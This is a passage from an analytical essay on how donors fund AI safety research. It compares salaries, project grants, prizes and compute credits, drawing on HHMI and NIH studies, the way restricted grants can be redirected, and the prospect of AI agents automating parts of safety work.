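More recently, somebody spent about 20 minutes looking up 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund, and found that at least 14 were doing relevant work. Coefficient Giving describes four recipients in more detail. One, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft to take a master's degree and now tests frontier models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another, Robi Rahman, moved from chemical engineering to Epoch AI and then to MIRI. Manifund's list of successes includes Joseph Bloom, who received $25,000 for six months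 of independent research and now leads model transparency work at the AI Security Institute.

Funders naturally describe the people who did well, some of whom would have done well anyway. Bryce Cai, who now works on AI and biosecurity at the nonprofit SecureBio, estimates that the move would have happened several months later without the grant. If such a grant cost $40,000 and brought a career forward by four months, it would have bought four months of extra work at a rate of $120,000 per year, on top of whatever the new employer paid. That could still be a good price, but it would be wrong to credit the grant with the whole career.

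The Transformative AI Fund has a different team from its predecessor, so donors can't assume that it will perform similarly. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that the organisation's evaluation of the old fund does not apply to the new one. The old fund's managers gave applications numerical ratings, so somebody with access to its files could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as suggested earlier for MATS.

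## Is it better to fund salaries or specific projects?

A donor who gives a researcher $150,000 can let them study whatever they think best for a year, or pay only for the work described in a proposal. A donor to a nonprofit has a similar choice between general support, which the nonprofit may spend as it likes, and a project grant with a budget and expected results. Some donors instead offer prizes for finished work or give computing power.

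| Form of funding | Who chooses the research | Who loses if it fails | What the funder can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support | The organisation's leaders | Mostly the funder | Accounts, hiring and overall record |
| Multi-year salary | The researcher | The funder, until the term ends | What the researcher has produced |
| Project grant | The researcher proposes and the funder approves | The funder, and the researcher if renewal depends on success | Spending and progress against the plan |
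| Prize | The funder sets the goal and entrants choose the method | The entrants | Whether an entry meets the rules |
| Gift in kind, such as compute | The researcher, within the limits of the gift | The funder loses the gift and the researcher loses time | How much the researcher used |

A missed milestone can mislead a funder, even though project grants look easiest to check. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes failed experiments that produced new methods, and null results that changed what researchers proposed next. Most monitoring systems miss both because they count publications and citations.

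A salary for one researcher also doesn't pay the people who would work with them. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) matched records of the staff on NIH-funded projects to biomedical publications, and found that the funding had its largest effects on papers that the scientist in charge did not co-author. A safety researcher who needs two engineers to run experiments might therefore achieve more with a project grant that pays all three than with a generous salary alone.

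### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best-known evidence for funding people instead of projects comes from American biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, usually appoints scientists for five years at first and lets them change direction whenever they like. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding while they look for other support. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called an R01, pays for a stated project over three to five years, and NIH is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

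*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

HHMI's scientists were more successful to begin with, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier papers, NIH funding, career stage and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good match and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI's choices. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

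By this method, HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number that reached the most-cited 1 per cent. HHMI's scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, which is consistent with taking bigger risks. Their advantage took four or five years to appear, so a funder that judged them after two years would have seen no benefit.

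The weights correct only for differences that show up in the data. HHMI's judges also studied each candidate's plans in depth, and they may have recognised people who were about to do their best work anyway. A critique on the blog Nintil points out that before their appointments, HHMI's scientists already had about 2.3 times as many top-1-per-cent papers as the prizewinners, and by the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many. The career totals include the earlier papers, so they understate how much the gap widened, but much of the gap clearly predated the funding.

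Talent alone does not easily explain the rise in unsuccessful papers, though the judges might also have favoured people who liked taking risks. A bigger difficulty is that HHMI gave its scientists large research budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees did. The study therefore doesn't show whether $1 million does more good as flexible funding than as project grants. HHMI's scientists did apply for about 40 per cent fewer NIH grants than the prizewinners, which left more NIH money for other people.

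### Later evidence on flexible grants

One part of NIH, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), has since offered flexible grants to a much wider group. Its MIRA grants last a year longer than its R01s and give scientists more freedom to change direction, according to NIGMS (2024).

MIRA grants are also more secure than R01s. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) reports that 86 per cent of MIRA renewal applications succeeded in 2021, compared with 45 per cent for R01s. This doesn't show that MIRA holders did better work, because NIGMS decides both kinds of renewal and wants MIRA to grow. The first established scientists in the programme also had to already hold two R01s or one unusually large one.

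Good Science Project cites unpublished 2022 NIGMS data in which MIRA holders had slightly higher productivity and citations than comparable R01 holders. This difference is much smaller than HHMI's near-doubling of top papers, so selection and bigger budgets may explain much of HHMI's apparent success. But average citations over a few years could also miss the rare breakthroughs that flexible grants are meant to encourage.

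Myers and Tham's *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) avoided the selection problem by asking American professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. But making a grant 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer changed the share of professors choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of funding for an extra year to spend the rest.

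Hardly anyone in AI safety has tenure. A three-year research budget may do little to encourage risk-taking if the researcher's own job ends after one year. A three-year salary would provide some of the security that tenure gives, so it might have more effect than the survey suggests. Myers and Tham think grant design matters mainly because it affects who applies, and long salaries could attract people who would never leave a permanent job for six months of funding.

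Short grants also take up researchers' time. Michael Lauer, who used to oversee NIH's external grants, told Scientific American that small grants keep scientists constantly raising money, and he also blamed the growing use of grants to pay salaries. Paying AI safety researchers directly for six months at a time would create the same problem.

Researchers are still studying whether to fund people or projects. UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) lists a British study called "People or Projects (PoP)?" The clearest answer would come from a randomised trial. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen some grantees by lottery after an initial expert review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues) used this lottery to compare 88 researchers who did or did not win.

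That trial compares funding with no funding. An AI safety funder could also compare types of funding by taking 100 people it has already decided to support and randomly assigning half to receive project grants and half to receive unrestricted money of the same value. The trial would cost little more than the grants, but judging by the HHMI results, the funder would probably have to wait at least five years for the full answer.

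### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Donors often use project grants to get more work on a topic they care about. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much this costs, using NIH calls for proposals that set aside money for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares applicants with equally good proposals who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also looked at which scientists entered each competition and how far they would have had to move from their previous work. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, which is more than any common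 type of NIH grant provides.

The $4 million would fund a whole laboratory rather than go to one person. The published study also found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost. However, the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work.

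In Sweden, winning a targeted grant seems to have made no difference to what scientists researched. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) studied 21 targeted calls between 2011 and 2018. Applicants' later papers moved towards the subject of the call more than those of similar scientists who had not applied, but winners moved no further than unsuccessful applicants. Perhaps writing the application gave applicants lasting ideas and collaborators, or they were already changing direction.

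The evidence from American energy research is more encouraging. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found that funded scientists moved closer to the topic of their grant than similar scientists did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that deliberately recruits people from outside clean energy, and smaller for general calls for proposals. If the comparison group consisted of scientists who did not apply for the grants, the Swedish results suggest that some of this movement would have happened without the money.

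A machine learning engineer can probably change topic more easily than a biologist with a specialised laboratory. But a donor who wants more work on a neglected safety problem should expect to get more for their money by funding people who are already interested in it, or by deliberately recruiting newcomers, than by offering established researchers grants to switch.

### Why a project grant can end up as raises

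Even when a grantee does what the grant agreement requires, the money may pay for something else. Suppose the nonprofit from earlier sections, which spends $4 million a year on 20 researchers' salaries and another $4 million on overheads, has already set aside $400,000 of this for a project to test models for deception. A donor then gives it $400,000 for that project.

| | No grant | $400,000 for the deception project | $400,000 with no conditions |
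|---|---|---|---|
| Deception project | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Everything else, including pay | $7,600,000 | $8,000,000 | $8,000,000 |

The donor receives a truthful report on the deception project. But the nonprofit no longer has to pay for the project, and can use the $400,000 it saves to give every researcher a $20,000 raise. The last two columns are identical, so the donor's condition had no effect.

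Salary grants have the same problem in reverse. If a donor pays the $200,000 salary of someone the nonprofit already employs, the nonprofit can leave that person's pay unchanged and spend the money it saves on compute, a new hire or raises for other staff.

If an organisation can move its other money freely, restricting a grant to a particular project changes spending on that project only when the grant is larger than what the organisation would have spent on it after receiving the same money without conditions. In that case, the organisation spends the amount of the grant on the project. Otherwise, it spends what it would have spent without the condition.

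Suppose the nonprofit had planned to spend $400,000 on the deception project. If it received an unrestricted grant of $1 million, it would raise that to only $450,000. If the grant is restricted to the project, the nonprofit must spend the full $1 million on it, including $550,000 that would otherwise have gone to other uses. But the nonprofit also saves the $400,000 it had planned to spend, so that part of the grant is effectively general support.

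Conditions work best with new organisations and independent researchers, who have no other money to move around. They also work when the grantee would never have funded the project with its own money, or when so much of its income is restricted that it has little to shift. A donor to an established nonprofit could agree to pay only for spending above the $400,000 already in the budget. That works for the first year, but afterwards the nonprofit has a reason to plan less spending of its own on anything it expects donors to fund.

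Researchers can redirect their effort, as well as their grant money, to other projects. Nintil notes that scientists have often done part of the proposed work before they apply, and use some of the grant for other things. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but strongly advised against the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi accepted the grant, put almost all his effort into the third project, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

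People retell that story because the gamble paid off, and we hear less about scientists who ignored good advice and wasted the money. Still, it shows that strictly enforcing a condition could prevent valuable work. A condition is useful when the donor knows something the grantee doesn't, or wants something different. If the donor chose the nonprofit because they trust its judgement, forcing it to spend $550,000 on its second choice makes little sense.

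### Calls for proposals in AI safety

AI safety funders now run calls much like NIH's. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call that closed in October 2026, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. They expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take under an hour for someone who already has a project in mind, and applicants should get a final decision within eight weeks.

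The short application form saves rejected applicants time, but people who already have a project in mind are the most likely to have other ways of paying for it. This may be less of a problem for the Astralis call at think tanks outside the United States, many of which Coefficient Giving was not funding in early 2025. These think tanks probably have little unrestricted money to move between projects, so the conditions on their grants should change what they do.

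### Does funding discourage ambitious research?

In May 2026 the safety researcher Dan Braun complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Braun wanted to thank people who had given up money and prestige to try to solve fundamental problems. Braun's examples of worthwhile ambitious work included agent foundations, the theory of deep learning and some research on the inner workings of models. Braun also guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, could earn more than ten times as much at a lab doing less ambitious work.

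One person replied that this was true of jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards whatever matters to the company now, but not of funding. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger safety guarantees. That is equivalent to about 11 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. The grantmaker did not think $40 million was enough, and said Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more.

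Others doubted that more ambition would help. One commenter thought that research on models' inner workings had probably been bad for the field, because the people doing it could have worked on something more useful. Another said that ambition often makes research worse by steering people away from interesting questions that they don't yet know how to scale up. These critics disagree with Braun about which research is valuable, and changing the type of grant would not settle that disagreement.

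In practice, the proposals are hard to judge. One commenter thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious ones, and that those people usually preferred their own ideas. Braun agreed that such grants are hard to make, since the work often has no short-term milestones and the researchers may have no obvious track record. But Braun said that leading researchers who study models' inner workings could review far more proposals than funders send them. If so, funders could improve their decisions quite cheaply by paying for more reviews.

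HHMI avoided much of this difficulty by choosing scientists who already had a big success. AI safety has fewer such people, so its funders have to take more chances on newcomers. With $6 million, a funder could pay 10 researchers $200,000 a year for three years. Or it could pay 20 researchers that salary for one year and then keep the best five for two more.

Nintil describes a 2015 model that favours funding many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed pool of projects, whereas researchers who expect a strict review after one year will propose work that looks good by then. Project funding therefore seems better for engineers who are testing whether they like safety research, and salary funding for somebody with a difficult theory to work out.

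### Paying for results

A prize removes the need to judge proposals, because the funder pays only for success. In the Ansari X Prize, 26 teams competing for $10 million spent over $100 million in total trying to build a private spacecraft. That was a bargain for the donors, but the losing teams had to cover their own costs.

If a project costs $400,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize, the prize would have to be at least $4 million for an entrant to break even on average. Even then, most independent researchers couldn't afford to risk the $400,000, so a large prize would mainly attract companies and nonprofits with reserves.

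To offer a prize, the funder must also be able to describe success in advance. No one can yet write a simple test for whether a powerful AI system will stay safe, and entrants might satisfy the rules without solving the real problem. Smaller rewards for well-defined jobs avoid some of these difficulties. A funder could offer $50,000 to anyone who reproduces the main result of an important paper or finds a serious error in it, and could cover the costs of entrants who have no savings.

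Prizes can also raise pay without adding any research. A surprise $100,000 award for a paper published last year is a gift to its authors. It affects future work only if other people come to expect similar awards, or if the winners use the money to continue their research.

### Compute credits and shared resources

The AI company Thinking Machines gives compute to researchers studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further. The company suggests topics such as safeguards that survive further training, but welcomes other ideas. It had recently released open-weight models of its own, so it stands to benefit from the research.

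A donor who wants to fund research without raising pay could give a nonprofit Tinker credits, which can't be spent on salaries. But like a grant restricted to compute, the credits free up cash for salaries if the nonprofit would have bought the compute anyway. If it had planned to spend $10,000 on Tinker and receives $50,000 in credits, it saves only $10,000. The other $40,000 is extra compute, which it may value at less than $40,000 in cash.

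Donors could also buy a pool of compute and give every qualified safety researcher a fixed allowance, without asking for proposals. A $5 million pool would give 250 people $20,000 each. This would save grantmakers' time and reach people who never apply for grants, though much of the compute might go to projects the donors would not have chosen. Limiting the pool to certain kinds of work would help, but someone would then have to check how people used their allowances.

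Data is better suited to sharing than compute, because hundreds of people can use the same dataset but only one researcher can use a given hour of processing time. Suppose a team spends $400,000 building a good set of tests for deception, and 40 groups would otherwise each have spent $20,000 on a worse one. The groups save $800,000 in total, so the field saves $400,000 after paying for the tests, and its results are easier to compare.

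### AI agents as an alternative to hiring

Researchers once used compute only as a tool, but it can now also run AI agents that do part of their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks without making the models much less capable.

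The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose the behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

For this kind of work, a donor should compare the price of compute with the price of a researcher. The nonprofit in the example pays about $400,000 a year for a researcher, including overheads. With a supply elasticity of 1, hiring one more researcher costs the whole field $600,000, because everyone's pay has to rise to attract that person. Safety nonprofits buy too little compute to affect its price, so $600,000 spent on agents buys $600,000 of their work. Agents become a better option relative to researchers as researchers become scarcer.

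But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measured. Somebody had to decide what counts as deception and build a test for it before the agents could start. Judging which research is worth doing also seems harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. Models that choose this poorly cannot yet replace the field's few dozen grantmakers or decide what a team of agents should study.

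A donation of compute could replace some engineers while making the people who choose problems and check results more valuable. If a research lead can direct 50 AI agents instead of five colleagues, a frontier lab has more reason to hire that person, and the nonprofit may have to offer a raise to keep them. Some of the money donors save on junior staff could then go to higher pay for a few senior researchers.
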